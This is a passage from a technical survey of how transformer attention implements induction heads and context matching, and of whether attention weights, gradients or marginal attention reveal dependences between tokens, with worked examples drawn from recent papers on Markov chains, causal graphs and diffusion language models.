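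In the chains with related contexts, trained models used partial matches even when a start token was available, and clearly outperformed every method that added a fixed amount to the counts. A version of the construction with only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ trainable did as well as the fully trained models. Training made $\beta_1$, the amount for the most recent token, larger than $\beta_2$. This makes sense because contexts that share their most recent token have similar continuations by design, while a shared older token is little evidence of similar continuations. D'Angelo and colleagues have not proved that these values are optimal.

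The attention patterns also support the explanation. In the first layer, one head copied the previous token and the other copied the token before that, while the second layer divided its attention according to the number of matches. The proof uses a simplified architecture that stores each copied token in a separate part of the residual stream. The mechanism doesn't depend on that simplification, because a standard transformer with feed-forward layers showed the same patterns. But all the models had only five types of token to match, and they were trained only to predict the last token in each sequence.

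### How many layers and heads are necessary

The construction needs one first-layer head for each token of context. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote et al., 2025) shows that far fewer heads are enough. According to its summary of earlier work, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a single layer with one head would need an exponentially larger hidden dimension than a two-layer model to perform even the order-1 task. Rajaraman and others had shown that three layers with one head each are enough for the order-$k$ task, for any $k$.

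The three-layer construction packs the whole context into one weighted average. For $k = 2$, its first layer computes a vector proportional to

$$u_n = x_n + 3\,x_{n-1}$$

at each position $n$, where each token stands for a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The second layer computes the same kind of average for the two tokens before position $n$:

$$v_n = 3\,x_{n-1} + 9\,x_{n-2}$$

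The powers of 3 record the order of the tokens. The third layer compares $u$ at the end of the text with $v$ at every earlier position, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 only if the two contexts are identical. If the current context is A B, then $u$ is 3A + B, and the comparison gives:

| Two tokens before the candidate position | $v$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 9A + 3B | 1.0 |
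| A C | 9A + 3C | 0.9 |
| B A | 9B + 3A | 0.6 |
| C B | 9C + 3B | 0.1 |

Multiplying the cosines by a large constant before the softmax puts nearly all the attention on exact matches. With a smaller constant, this construction would differ from the one by D'Angelo and colleagues in how it smooths the estimate, putting more attention on contexts that share the older token, such as A C, than on contexts that share the more recent one, such as C B.

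Ekbote and colleagues first show that two heads in the same layer can compute $u$ and $v$, instead of separate layers, which reduces the model to two layers with two heads in the first and one in the second. They then remove the extra head by computing $u$ from $v$ in the feed-forward layer. The oldest token in $v$ has more weight than all the others together, so a threshold can identify it. The feed-forward layer subtracts this token and adds the current one, which is still available in the residual stream. For $k = 2$, subtracting $9\,x_{n-2}$ from $v_n$ and adding $x_n$ gives exactly $u_n$.

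| Layers | Heads in each layer | Length of context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not even one token, unless the model is exponentially larger |
| 2 | $k$, then 1 | $k$ tokens |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Any fixed $k$ |
| 2 | 2, then 1 | Any fixed $k$ |
| 2 | 1, 1 | Any fixed $k$ |

Earlier papers argued that shallow models need a number of heads proportional to $k$. Those papers studied models without feed-forward layers, whereas Ekbote and colleagues rely on a feed-forward layer and layer normalization, a standard step that rescales vectors.

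The embedding dimension doesn't depend on $k$, but the number of bits per parameter has to grow with $k$, because all $k$ tokens must remain distinguishable in a single average. For $k = 2$, the closest wrong context in the table has a cosine of 0.9, which is 0.1 below a perfect match. For $k = 5$, a context that differs only in its most recent token can come within 0.00014 of a perfect match, so the constant that separates right from wrong contexts has to be correspondingly larger.

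Training can nevertheless find a solution of this kind, at least for short contexts. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on order-3 chains. Its first-layer head attended to the three preceding tokens, with more weight on the older ones, as in the construction. Their proof that gradient descent finds the right solution covers only order-1 chains and a reduced model, in which training adjusts the position parameters and the scale of the second layer's scores, and everything else is set correctly in advance.

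### Choosing which earlier token matters

In an order-$k$ chain, the relevant tokens are always the last $k$. A model can store such a fixed pattern in its weights, and *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that training does this in a simplified two-layer model. But in English, the distance between a verb and the noun it agrees with varies from sentence to sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun is four words back.

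*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) introduces a task in which each token depends on just one earlier token, at a distance called the lag. The lag is constant within a sequence but changes from one sequence to the next, while the table of transition probabilities stays the same. The model can learn the table in training, but it has to infer the lag from each sequence.

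Suppose there are two types of token, and each token has a 90% chance of repeating the token a fixed number of positions earlier. This number, the lag, is either 1 or 2. The text A B A B A B is strong evidence for a lag of 2, because each of the last four tokens had a probability of 90% if the lag is 2, but only 10% if it is 1. Three attention layers can use this evidence to predict the next token.

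1. The first layer looks back from each token to its possible sources and weights them by how likely each was to produce that token. Its QK table stores the logarithms of the transition probabilities, which the softmax turns into shares. In the example, the token two places back gets a weight of 0.9, and the previous token gets 0.1.
2. The second layer averages these weights over the whole text, separately for each lag. The averages are 0.9 for lag 2 and 0.1 for lag 1.
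3. The third layer multiplies the averages by a large constant and uses them as scores. It therefore attends to the second-to-last token, A, which is two places before the token to be predicted. The output matrix then applies the transition table and gives A a probability of 90%.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion call the last step a selective induction head. Once the lag is known, only one earlier token is informative about the next. The others are used to identify that token. A score between two positions in the third layer thus depends on evidence from the entire text, although it is still the dot product of two vectors.

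The experiments used five types of token and texts of 128 tokens. Trained three-layer models predicted about as well as a method that picks the most likely lag and uses the true transition table. The attention patterns in the first and third layers nearly matched those in the construction. The second layer's pattern differed somewhat, probably because there are many ways to collect the same evidence. Attention-only models with two layers failed with every combination of heads tested, and using more than three layers did not improve the results.

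The two-layer models failed in experiments, which does not prove that two layers are too few. In principle, a two-layer model could treat the sequence as an ordinary order-3 chain if the lag is at most 3. But it would need enough examples of all 125 possible contexts, each with five possible continuations, and a text of 128 tokens is much too short to provide them. Feed-forward layers might also help, as they did in the work of Ekbote and colleagues.

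There is also no full proof that the construction always finds the right lag. The correct method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens under each lag, whereas the construction averages normalized shares. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion proved that the true lag has the highest expected share when there are only two possible lags, or when the possible source tokens are independent. For other cases they rely on simulations. Some trained models did better than the construction when both had only one head in the second layer, so these models had learned a more efficient method, which the researchers could not explain.

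### Weighing several lags at once

Often more than one earlier token is relevant. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, extend the task so that the lag can change at every token. Each sequence has its own weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ for the $m$ possible lags, and the next token has probability

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, \pi(x_{t-g}, x_t)$$

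where $\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities, which is again the same for all sequences. For three lags and five types of token, this model has 22 free parameters, while a general order-3 chain has 500. The small number makes it feasible to estimate the weights from a single text.

The best prediction averages over all possible values of the weights, in proportion to how well each explains the text. This average has no simple formula, but D'Angelo and Flammarion show that three attention layers with one head each can approximate it, using the same first step as a selective induction head. The model starts with equal weights on all lags, estimates how much each one contributed to each token, and shifts weight toward the lags that contributed most. This amounts to one step of mirror descent, an optimization method suited to quantities that must be positive and sum to one.

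The approximation is good when there is little evidence. Suppose there are two possible lags, with the 90% transition table from the previous example, and a single observed token favours lag 2. With the step size for which the theory predicts agreement, the exact average and the one-step estimate both give lag 2 a weight of 0.63. After four such tokens, the exact average gives lag 2 a weight of 0.81, but the one-step estimate gives it 0.89. The step size therefore has to shrink as the text gets longer, and the theory suggests making it inversely proportional to the length.

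Trained three-layer models matched the one-step estimate in both predictions and attention patterns. Their predictions were close to the best possible on short sequences but fell short of it on longer ones. Five-layer models performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion stress that this compares only performance, and they do not claim that the five-layer models carry out two steps.

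### From synthetic chains to language models

In nearly all these experiments, researchers knew the exact process that generated the data, so they could tell how a perfect predictor would behave. Feder and Urbanke (2026) took this approach furthest in *Learning Source Structure*, using order-1 chains with up to 64 token types and models with up to 26 million parameters. They compared each transformer with a Bayesian predictor that knows how the chains are generated but not the current chain's probabilities.

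One test compared two four-layer models to find when a model benefits from looking up what followed a token last time. One was trained on normal sequences and the other on sequences with the tokens shuffled, so the second could learn how common each token was but not what tended to follow it. Both then predicted the same unshuffled sequences, and the difference in their losses measured how much token order helped. In chains where the next token does not depend on the current one, the model trained on normal sequences did slightly worse, as theory predicts. In chains with a fairly strong dependence, it gained 0.263 bits per token after 64 tokens, compared with a theoretical gain of 0.262 bits.

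In another test, the current token had never appeared before, so there was no earlier continuation to copy. When all the contexts in a chain favoured the same tokens, eight-layer models used what had followed other tokens and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. A model trained on chains without such a shared preference predicted almost uniformly. The eight-layer models borrowed between contexts, as partial matching does, but Feder and Urbanke measured only predictions, and they note that matching the Bayesian predictor's loss does not establish that a model performs the Bayesian calculation.

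Evidence from language models is more limited. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also contain many induction heads, built with previous-token heads as in the small models, but they left the evidence for a later paper. Their test with repeated random tokens shows that small models trained on real text learn a general method for copying and don't just memorize phrases. The test doesn't show how these heads combine several partial matches.

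D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion cite Nguyen's experiments as a sign that similar mechanisms operate in natural language. But Nguyen's n-gram rules looked up continuations in the training data, not in the model's input. The rules could fit the model's predictions well even if the model had stored the statistics in its weights and used no induction heads.

Synthetic tasks that use a new chain in every sequence force models to rely on the current text, because probabilities stored in training are useless. In ordinary language, most word combinations have similar probabilities from one document to the next, so a model can learn them in training and needs induction heads mainly for names, unusual phrases and other patterns specific to a document. D'Angelo and Flammarion's task is closer to language because the model can store the transition table and has to infer only the importance of each lag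 from the text. They suggest that large models may likewise store short-range statistics and adjust the influence of each earlier token to the context, but their experiments did not include natural text.

Exact matches are also much rarer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens than with a vocabulary of five. A language model may need to treat "the red car" and "the blue car" as partly the same context, but the matching rule of D'Angelo and colleagues scores "red" and "blue" the same as any other pair of different tokens. Since the QK circuit works with vectors, it could give similar words intermediate scores, and the exponential would still multiply the effects of several approximate matches. None of these studies measured whether induction heads in large language models do this.

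## Whether attention weights show which tokens depend on which

Attention weights are easy to extract from a model, and a high weight between two tokens can indicate that one depends on the other. It does in a selective induction head, whose third layer attends to the one earlier token that matters. This is hard to check for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true dependences. The clearest evidence comes from artificial sequences whose dependences the researchers chose.

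### Sequences from a hidden graph

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee generate sequences from a hidden graph that is the same for every sequence. Each position has at most one parent, which comes earlier in the sequence. A token with a parent depends directly only on that parent, through a table of transition probabilities that changes from one sequence to the next. The last token is drawn uniformly at random, and the model must predict the token that would follow it under that sequence's table. If every token's parent is the token just before it, this is the order-1 Markov chain task, and the solution is an induction head.

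The same solution works for other graphs, with each token's parent in place of the previous token. The first layer copies each token's parent, and the second attends from the last token to every position whose parent matches it. Two-layer models with one head per layer learned this solution in training, and their first-layer position scores converged to the hidden graph.

The proof shows why the parent wins. For a given token, let $\alpha_j$ be its current attention weight on position $j$, and let $g_j$ measure how much attention to position $j$ would help the prediction. Apart from a small error, gradient descent changes the score of position $j$ at a rate proportional to

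$$\alpha_j \Big(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k\Big)$$

so a score rises only if its $g_j$ is above the current weighted average. For the parent, $g_j$ equals the mutual information between the two tokens given the transition table, in a version that uses squared deviations from independence instead of logarithms. For any other position, $g_j$ is at most the average of two values: the parent's mutual information with the token and position $j$'s own.

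By the data processing inequality, an extra random step cannot add information. The current token is related to all other earlier tokens only through its parent, so none of them can be more informative about it than the parent is. Under the theorem's conditions they are strictly less informative, so $g_j$ is largest for the parent.

Suppose one transition table produces the chain of + and − tokens from the section on direct dependence, where a token has a correlation of 0.8 with its parent and 0.64 with its grandparent. The corresponding values of $g_j$, 0.64 and 0.51, are both positive, so the grandparent's score may rise at first. Once the parent has most of the weight, the weighted average exceeds 0.51 and the grandparent's score falls. The theorem guarantees that the parent ends up with nearly all the attention in long sequences. The grandparent gets almost no weight despite its correlation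 of 0.64, so the final weights mark direct links and are not proportional to mutual information.

The theorem covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only the position scores of the first layer and then the token scores of the second. Even in this model, many attention weights do not correspond to dependences. Tokens without a parent spread their first-layer attention evenly over the earlier positions. The last token is drawn independently of the earlier tokens, yet in the second layer it attends strongly to every position whose parent has the same value as it does. The model uses those positions as evidence about the transition table. Averaging the attention of both layers would therefore mix weights that reflect the hidden graph with weights that do not.

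### Several parents

Most words in a text depend on more than one other word. For tokens with $k$ parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a two-layer model with $k$ heads in the first layer, one for each parent. In models trained on sequences with two or three parents per token, each first-layer head attended to a different parent. No one has proved that training always produces this result, because a proof would have to show how heads that start out alike come to attend to different parents.

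Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, call the danger head collapse. If training rewards every head for attending where mutual information is highest, all the heads choose the same parent, and this also happened in their experiments. To prevent it, they give each head its own target. Let $\pi^{\ell}(x_i \mid x_j)$ be the distribution of a token given its parent number $\ell$ alone, averaged over the other parents. Head $\ell$ then receives a reward for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ in proportion to

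$$\sum_{x_i,\,x_j} p(x_j)\,\pi^{\ell}(x_i \mid x_j)\,\log \frac{p(x_i,x_j)}{p(x_i)\,p(x_j)}$$

averaged over transition tables. The factors before the logarithm describe the relation that head $\ell$ should find, and the logarithm describes how tokens $i$ and $j$ are actually related. The sum is largest when the two match, which happens when $j$ is parent number $\ell$. Cheng and colleagues prove that training then puts nearly all of each head's attention on the right parent, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence. In experiments, two heads recovered a graph of ten positions in which most tokens had two parents.

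We can infer less about language models from this result than from the single-parent theorem. Nichani and colleagues trained their model to predict tokens, but the model of Cheng and colleagues outputs its own attention pattern rather than a prediction, and its training objective already describes the relation each head should find. The result shows that gradient training can encode a graph whose nodes have several parents in attention weights, but not that training on language modelling would produce this encoding.

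### Parents that matter only together

Both proofs rely on the mutual information between pairs of tokens, which is zero in the two-coin example. In the noisy version of that example, with the coins as parents, knowing only one parent leaves the token at 50–50, so $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are identical, but Cheng and colleagues have to assume that they differ. The logarithm in their formula is also zero for both parents, so the heads get no more reward for attending to a parent than to an unrelated token.

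Ordinary training might still succeed. If one head happens to attend slightly more to the first parent and another to the second, the model can use the two heads together to predict a little better, and training can then strengthen both tendencies.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, tested attention on relations of this kind as part of their work on diffusion language models. These are masked models that write a text by starting with nothing but blanks and filling them in over several steps. Kim and colleagues trained small eight-layer versions on sequences of nine tokens. The first five, $X_1$ to $X_5$, are independent random draws from 0, 1 and 2. The other four are sums:

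$$Y_i = (X_i + X_{i+1}) \bmod 3$$

As with the coins, the two tokens in each of the 36 pairs in such a sequence are independent, but any two of $X_i$, $X_{i+1}$ and $Y_i$ determine the third. This links the two tokens in each of the 12 pairs that fall within a triple.

Kim and colleagues averaged the attention weights over both directions, all heads and the top two layers. A randomly chosen linked pair had a higher average than a randomly chosen unlinked pair about 93% of the time, and linked pairs received 2.2 times as much attention on average. After ordinary masked training, attention weights can thus reflect relations that don't appear in pairwise statistics at all. The test was easy in some ways, because the links were between the same positions in every sequence. An attention map also shows a three-way relation as three links between pairs, just as it would show three separate pairwise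 dependencies.

### Reading a covariance matrix from attention

In natural text, the dependences are unknown and differ from sentence to sentence. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) argue in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* that one can recover them for a single text from the last layer's attention matrix $A$. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights that token $i$ puts on every token.

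1. The output of a head, before its output matrix, is $AV$, where $V$ has one row of values per token. Treat each column of $V$ as a random sample that gives every token one number. If these numbers have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between tokens, the covariance matrix of the outputs is $AA^{\top}$.
2. Suppose that the outputs follow a linear causal model, $X = GX + \Lambda U$, where $G_{ij}$ is the direct effect of token $j$ on token $i$, $U$ is independent noise and $\Lambda$ sets its scale. Solving for $X$ gives $X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U$, whose covariance has the same form as $AA^{\top}$, with $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ in place of $A$. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat $A$ as a table of total effects, which add up the influence of one token on another along every path.
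3. Compute partial correlations from $AA^{\top}$. These are the correlations that remain between two tokens after accounting for others. A standard causal discovery algorithm then removes the link between any two tokens whose partial correlation is close to zero.

Each entry of $AA^{\top}$ measures the overlap between two rows of attention weights, so two tokens count as correlated if they attend to the same tokens.

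The method works if attention contains total effects. In the Gaussian chain from the section on direct dependence, the first variable affects the third only through the second. The table compares two attention patterns for this chain. In both, the first token attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention between the first and itself (0.57 and 0.43 in the upper row, 0.5 each in the lower row).

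| Weights of token 3 on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | What they represent | Correlation of tokens 1 and 3 | Correlation after accounting for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37, 0.28, 0.35 | Total effects | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Direct links only | 0 | −0.58 |

The upper row gives the correct answer for the chain, and the lower row gives the opposite. If each token attends only to itself and its direct parent, $AA^{\top}$ implies that the two ends are independent until the middle token is known, and dependent afterwards. The hidden-graph experiments suggest that this error could occur in practice, because training there produced attention to direct parents. Language model training doesn't require the last layer to store total effects.

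The assumption about $V$ is also weak. Rohekar and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes the distribution of sums and does not make the values of different tokens uncorrelated. By the last layer, earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. If every token attends only to itself in the last layer, $AA^{\top}$ implies that all tokens are independent, even if earlier layers have connected them all. Rohekar and colleagues treat the earlier layers as context that enters through $U$, but their derivation requires the entries of $U$ to be independent.

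They prove that the method finds the right graph, except for differences that conditional independence can't settle, if three main conditions hold. A causal model of the assumed kind must have generated every training sequence, each token's output vector must identify that token, and the only independences must be those the graph implies. The two coins violate the last condition, because each coin is independent of the match despite being one of its causes.

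The evidence for the method comes from using it to explain predictions. Rohekar and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words responsible for each classification by a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews of 60 tokens, the sets averaged 3.5 words when found with their graphs, 13.1 with a search guided by the raw attention weights, and 6.4 with a refined version of that search. In a film recommendation system, their sets were smaller than those from raw attention in about a quarter of sessions and larger in a tenth. The method therefore extracts useful information from attention that the individual weights do not show. But neither task has a known graph, so the small sets do not establish that the conditional independences are right.

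### Gradients instead of attention

An attention weight describes one step inside a model, while a gradient measures how the final output responds to a small change in an input, through all the layers at once. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use gradients to recover causal graphs from simulated time series, in which transformers predict the next values of several variables from their past values. To test whether a past value $x_j$ affects variable $i$, they consider

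$$H_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x_i \mid \text{past})}{\partial x_j}\right)^{2}\right]$$

A proof shows that $H_{ij}$ is above zero exactly when $x_j$ is a direct cause. It assumes that every cause comes at least one time step before its effect, that the model reads far enough back to include all causes, that no hidden variable creates false links, and that effects do not cancel exactly.

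Because of the square, the test also detects some causes that matter only in combination. Suppose the next value is $x_1x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0. Neither is correlated with the next value. The derivative of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages to zero, but its square has a positive average. Partial correlations, which Rohekar and colleagues use, would miss both causes.

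In practice, Wang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to gradients that gives more stable results. They avoided raw attention because each position in a deep layer contains information from many tokens, so a weight on a position isn't a weight on the original token there. In their experiments with one-layer transformers, graphs read from attention were fairly accurate and resembled those from relevance scores, but in deep transformers they captured little of the structure. Relevance scores recovered the graphs about as well as established causal discovery methods or better, although accuracy fell when hidden variables affected the data.

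The choice also reflects an older dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Early work often treated them as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against this. Wang and colleagues cite their paper among several that found attention weights easy to manipulate and inconsistent with the effects of changing the input. Rohekar and colleagues cite a reply which found that whether the weights explain predictions depends on the task.

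Gradients are also limited in text because they show which tokens a prediction uses, and a left-to-right model sometimes has to use tokens that have no direct link to the next one. This happened when the two ends of the Gaussian chain came first. The problem doesn't arise in the time-series experiments under their assumption that all direct causes come earlier.

### What 67 language models have in common

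Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention across 67 models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. For each token in a text, they took the attention weight it receives from every position, multiplied it by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, and averaged over positions and heads. This gives one number per token, which they call marginal attention. They then ranked the tokens and removed the effect of position in the text.

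On 850 documents, each model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66. The correlation was 0.76 between two individual models and close to zero between rankings from different documents. Ten training runs of one model that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of 0.94 with one another, so 0.87 is fairly close to the highest one could expect. Models with different architectures were much less alike in how they distributed attention over shallow and deep heads, with a correlation of only 0.37.

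Maiorca and colleagues also compared marginal attention with sensitivity, which they measured by how much a small change in a token's embedding affects the logits at all later positions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the two had a correlation of 0.635. The correlation was 0.534 when they left out the factor for the length of the written vector.

In a single layer, attention is related to sensitivity because, with the weights held fixed, the effect of token $j$ on position $i$ through one head is the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times the head's OV matrix. The sizes of these effects add up to roughly the total sensitivity, as long as the heads do not cancel one another. In four trained models, the combined effect of the heads was at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads wrote in unrelated directions. In a model with many layers, information can also reach a position through intermediate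 tokens, and the sum leaves out these paths.

This is compatible with the finding that attention is a poor guide in deep transformers. Wang and colleagues tried to identify individual links, whereas Maiorca and colleagues averaged over hundreds of heads and positions and asked only which tokens matter overall. Even then, a correlation of 0.635 leaves more than half of the variation in rankings unexplained.

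The agreement among models doesn't seem to come from attention itself. Maiorca and colleagues measured sensitivity in Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention, and compared it with the consensus of the attention-based models. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.47 for four Mamba models, and 0.50 for the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer. Pythia-410M's agreement with other models stayed near zero early in training, began to rise only when the model predicted text better than token-pair statistics do, and eventually reached 0.84. A theorem in the same paper helps explain this by showing that if two models respond smoothly to small changes and have similar next-token logits, their sensitivities must also be similar. The theorem doesn't cover the link from sensitivity to attention, which is an empirical finding.

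The results do not show that models agree on which token depends on which. Suppose token 3 attends only to token 1, and token 4 only to token 2. If tokens 3 and 4 swapped targets, every dependence would change, but tokens 1 and 2 would still receive the same total attention. Some of the agreement does not require relations between words. Among the Pythia models, which share a tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 after shuffling the words and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts were shorter, so these figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest that a large part of the ranking reflects the tokens themselves.

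Attention can also be a poor guide to what a model will need later. To save memory, Maiorca and colleagues kept only a quarter of the keys and values that Qwen3-8B stores for a text, keeping more for heads with more attention. The model scored 61.1 on a set of long-text tasks when they measured attention during its first reading of the text, and 94.8 when they measured it while the model repeated the text. With all keys and values kept, the model scored 95.4.

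### How influence falls with distance

Maiorca and colleagues also measured how a token's influence changes with distance. They used gradients of the log-probability of the actual next token instead of attention weights, so their results include influence that passes through intermediate tokens.

Influence fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent between about one half and two thirds, so a token 100 times as far away had between about a twentieth and a tenth of the influence. The small effects of distant tokens add up because there are so many of them. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, between a fifth and a third of the total influence came from tokens more than 512 places back. Influence declined more slowly in larger models. It followed the same pattern in the models without attention, which suggests that the decline is mostly a property of predicting text.

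These shares measure sensitivity, not how much worse the predictions would be without the distant tokens. If hundreds of earlier words each indicate slightly that an article is about football, they all have some influence, but removing most of them would make little difference. Gradients also describe the effect of very small changes to an embedding, while replacing a word is a large change.

### Choosing which blanks to fill in together

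The question matters in practice for diffusion language models. They run faster when they fill in several blanks at once, but they then choose each token without conditioning on the others. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of a sum that starts with "1 +" and has blanks for the second number and the result. Several digits are plausible in each blank, so filling both at once could produce "1 + 2 = 5".

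If a model fills in all the blanks in one step, the error (measured as a difference in average log-probability) equals the total correlation of the tokens, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y_1$ in the sequences of Kim and colleagues, this is $3\log_2 3 - 2\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, although every pair has zero mutual information. In *Adaptation to Intrinsic Dependence in Diffusion Language Models*, Zhao and Cai (2026) reduce the error without identifying which tokens depend on each other. Their method fills in a random number of randomly chosen blanks at each step, and they prove that the error is at most about the total correlation divided by the number of steps, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the length of the text.

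Other methods use attention to choose which blanks to fill in. Kim and colleagues link two blanks if the average attention between them is high, then fill in blanks that have no links to one another. *DAWN* (2026) describes a similar method and reports that filling in linked blanks one after the other gives more consistent text. *DOS* (2026) instead starts with the blanks that attend most to visible tokens.

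Kim and colleagues argue that if position $i$ puts little weight on position $j$, the token at $j$ hardly affects the prediction at $i$. But two tokens can also depend on each other indirectly, through other blanks. Suppose that $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are visible and that $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are blank. $X_1$ and $X_3$ have no direct link, but each determines the other, because $X_1 - X_3$ must equal $Y_1 - Y_2$ (modulo 3). Filling in both at once would be right only a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge such indirect dependence but consider it negligible in natural language. Their method also favours blanks with many links, so here it would begin with $X_2$, which determines the other two.

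Kim and colleagues' method was more accurate on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, than methods based on the model's confidence in each separate token, for the same number of steps. This suggests that attention contains useful information about dependence in real text. The distance between blanks could explain part of the gain, because the method tends to choose blanks that are spread out. Comparing it with a rule that considers only distance and fills far-apart blanks together would help separate the two explanations.

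Ringel and colleagues measure dependence directly, as the average change in the prediction at blank $i$ when the token at blank $j$ is revealed. They measure this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Since an exact calculation needs an extra run of the model for every blank, they train a small predictor to estimate it from the last layer's vectors. Like an attention head, the predictor computes a dot product of a query and a key, but it converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so one blank can depend strongly on several others. Using these estimates made Dream 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast, with accuracy equal to or better than that of methods based on confidence or on how stable each prediction is between steps.

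They also prove a limit on the error, assuming that several tokens together never affect a prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ringel and colleagues found that this assumption holds in practice on a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. The assumption fails for the sums modulo 3, because revealing $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone has no effect on the prediction for $Y_1$, but revealing both makes $Y_1$ certain, a change of 2/3. A perfect measurement of pairwise effects would therefore allow a model to fill in all three blanks at once, and the result would be consistent only a third of the time. The attention maps of Kim and colleagues did show most of these links, so attention can be more informative about such relations than an exact measurement of how one token affects another.

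## Position and content in attention scores

Words that depend on each other tend to be close together. A head that ignored the words and always attended to the nearest few tokens would therefore put a lot of weight on dependent pairs, and its attention map could look as if the head had found relations between words. To show that a head responds to more than nearness, an experiment has to hold distance fixed and vary something else. Three tests do this, in order of increasing strength:

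- The identity test compares tokens at the same distance from the current token, across many texts. A head passes if its attention varies with which token is there.
- The replacement test changes the content at one position and leaves the rest of the text alone. A head passes if its attention to that position changes.
- The third-token test keeps two tokens and the distance between them the same and changes another token. A head passes if the attention between the two changes.

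A head can pass the identity test by coincidence, because texts with a comma at a given distance may differ from texts without one in other ways. The replacement test rules this out, but a head that gives every noun extra weight, regardless of the rest of the text, would still pass it. Only the third-token test checks for links that hold in some contexts but not others. In the sentence about the chicken, a masked model passes this test if replacing "tired" with "wide" lowers its attention from "it" to "chicken".

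Softmax makes the third-token test too easy if we apply it to attention weights, because a third token can change them through the denominator alone, as in "referee blew the". The ratio of two weights avoids this problem, because both have the same denominator:

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

If changing some other token alters this ratio, at least one of the two scores has changed. Only heads in the second layer or later can pass this stricter version, because a first-layer score depends on just two tokens and their positions.

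### A positional kernel times a content factor

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows that position and content nearly separate in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so a key is roughly the sum of a part for the position and a part for the token. The score is then also a sum of two parts, and the exponential in the softmax turns this sum into a product:

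$$\alpha_{ni} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{ni} \cdot \text{content}(x_i)}{\sum_{j \le n} \text{pos}_{nj} \cdot \text{content}(x_j)}$$

Here $n$ is the current position and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. The positional kernel, $\text{pos}$, is the attention pattern the head would have if all tokens were identical. The content factor raises or lowers the weight of a particular token. Both also depend on the current token, but the kernel does so only weakly.

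The split is approximate, because layer normalization rescales the sum of the embedding and position vector before it reaches the head. For the six heads that Gibson studied in detail, the approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to different positions.

A small example with made-up numbers, leaving out the current token itself, shows how the factors combine:

| | Three tokens back | Two tokens back | One token back |
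|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Content factor | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The kernel favours the nearest token over the farthest by six to one, but the content factor makes up the difference.

Gibson found three types of kernel in the first layer. Local heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, slowly decaying heads attend to a long stretch of text with gradually declining weight, and uniform heads attend to all positions about equally. The six heads studied in detail are all slowly decaying. Three of them favour very common words such as "the" to varying degrees, so they pass the identity test. This means they must also pass the replacement test, because a key in the first layer contains only a token and its position.

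Changing a third token can affect these weights only through the denominator, and this effect is small in heads with a broad kernel. If we treat the tokens as independent random draws, the variance of the denominator grows with the sum of the squared kernel weights. This sum is 0.002 for a uniform kernel over 500 tokens, but at least 0.25 for a kernel that puts half its weight on one token.

Gibson used this stability to treat the combined output of the six heads as a weighted sum over the words in the text. He could then use the model's parameters and the denominators from a single sample text to find feed-forward neurons that respond to the surrounding text as a whole. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English: "favour" and "London" push it one way, and "favor" and "Texas" push it the other. Heads like these collect evidence about the topic or style of a text instead of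 linking particular words. Such information makes "referee" redundant as a clue to "goal" in the news articles from the first section.

### How rotary encoding carries position

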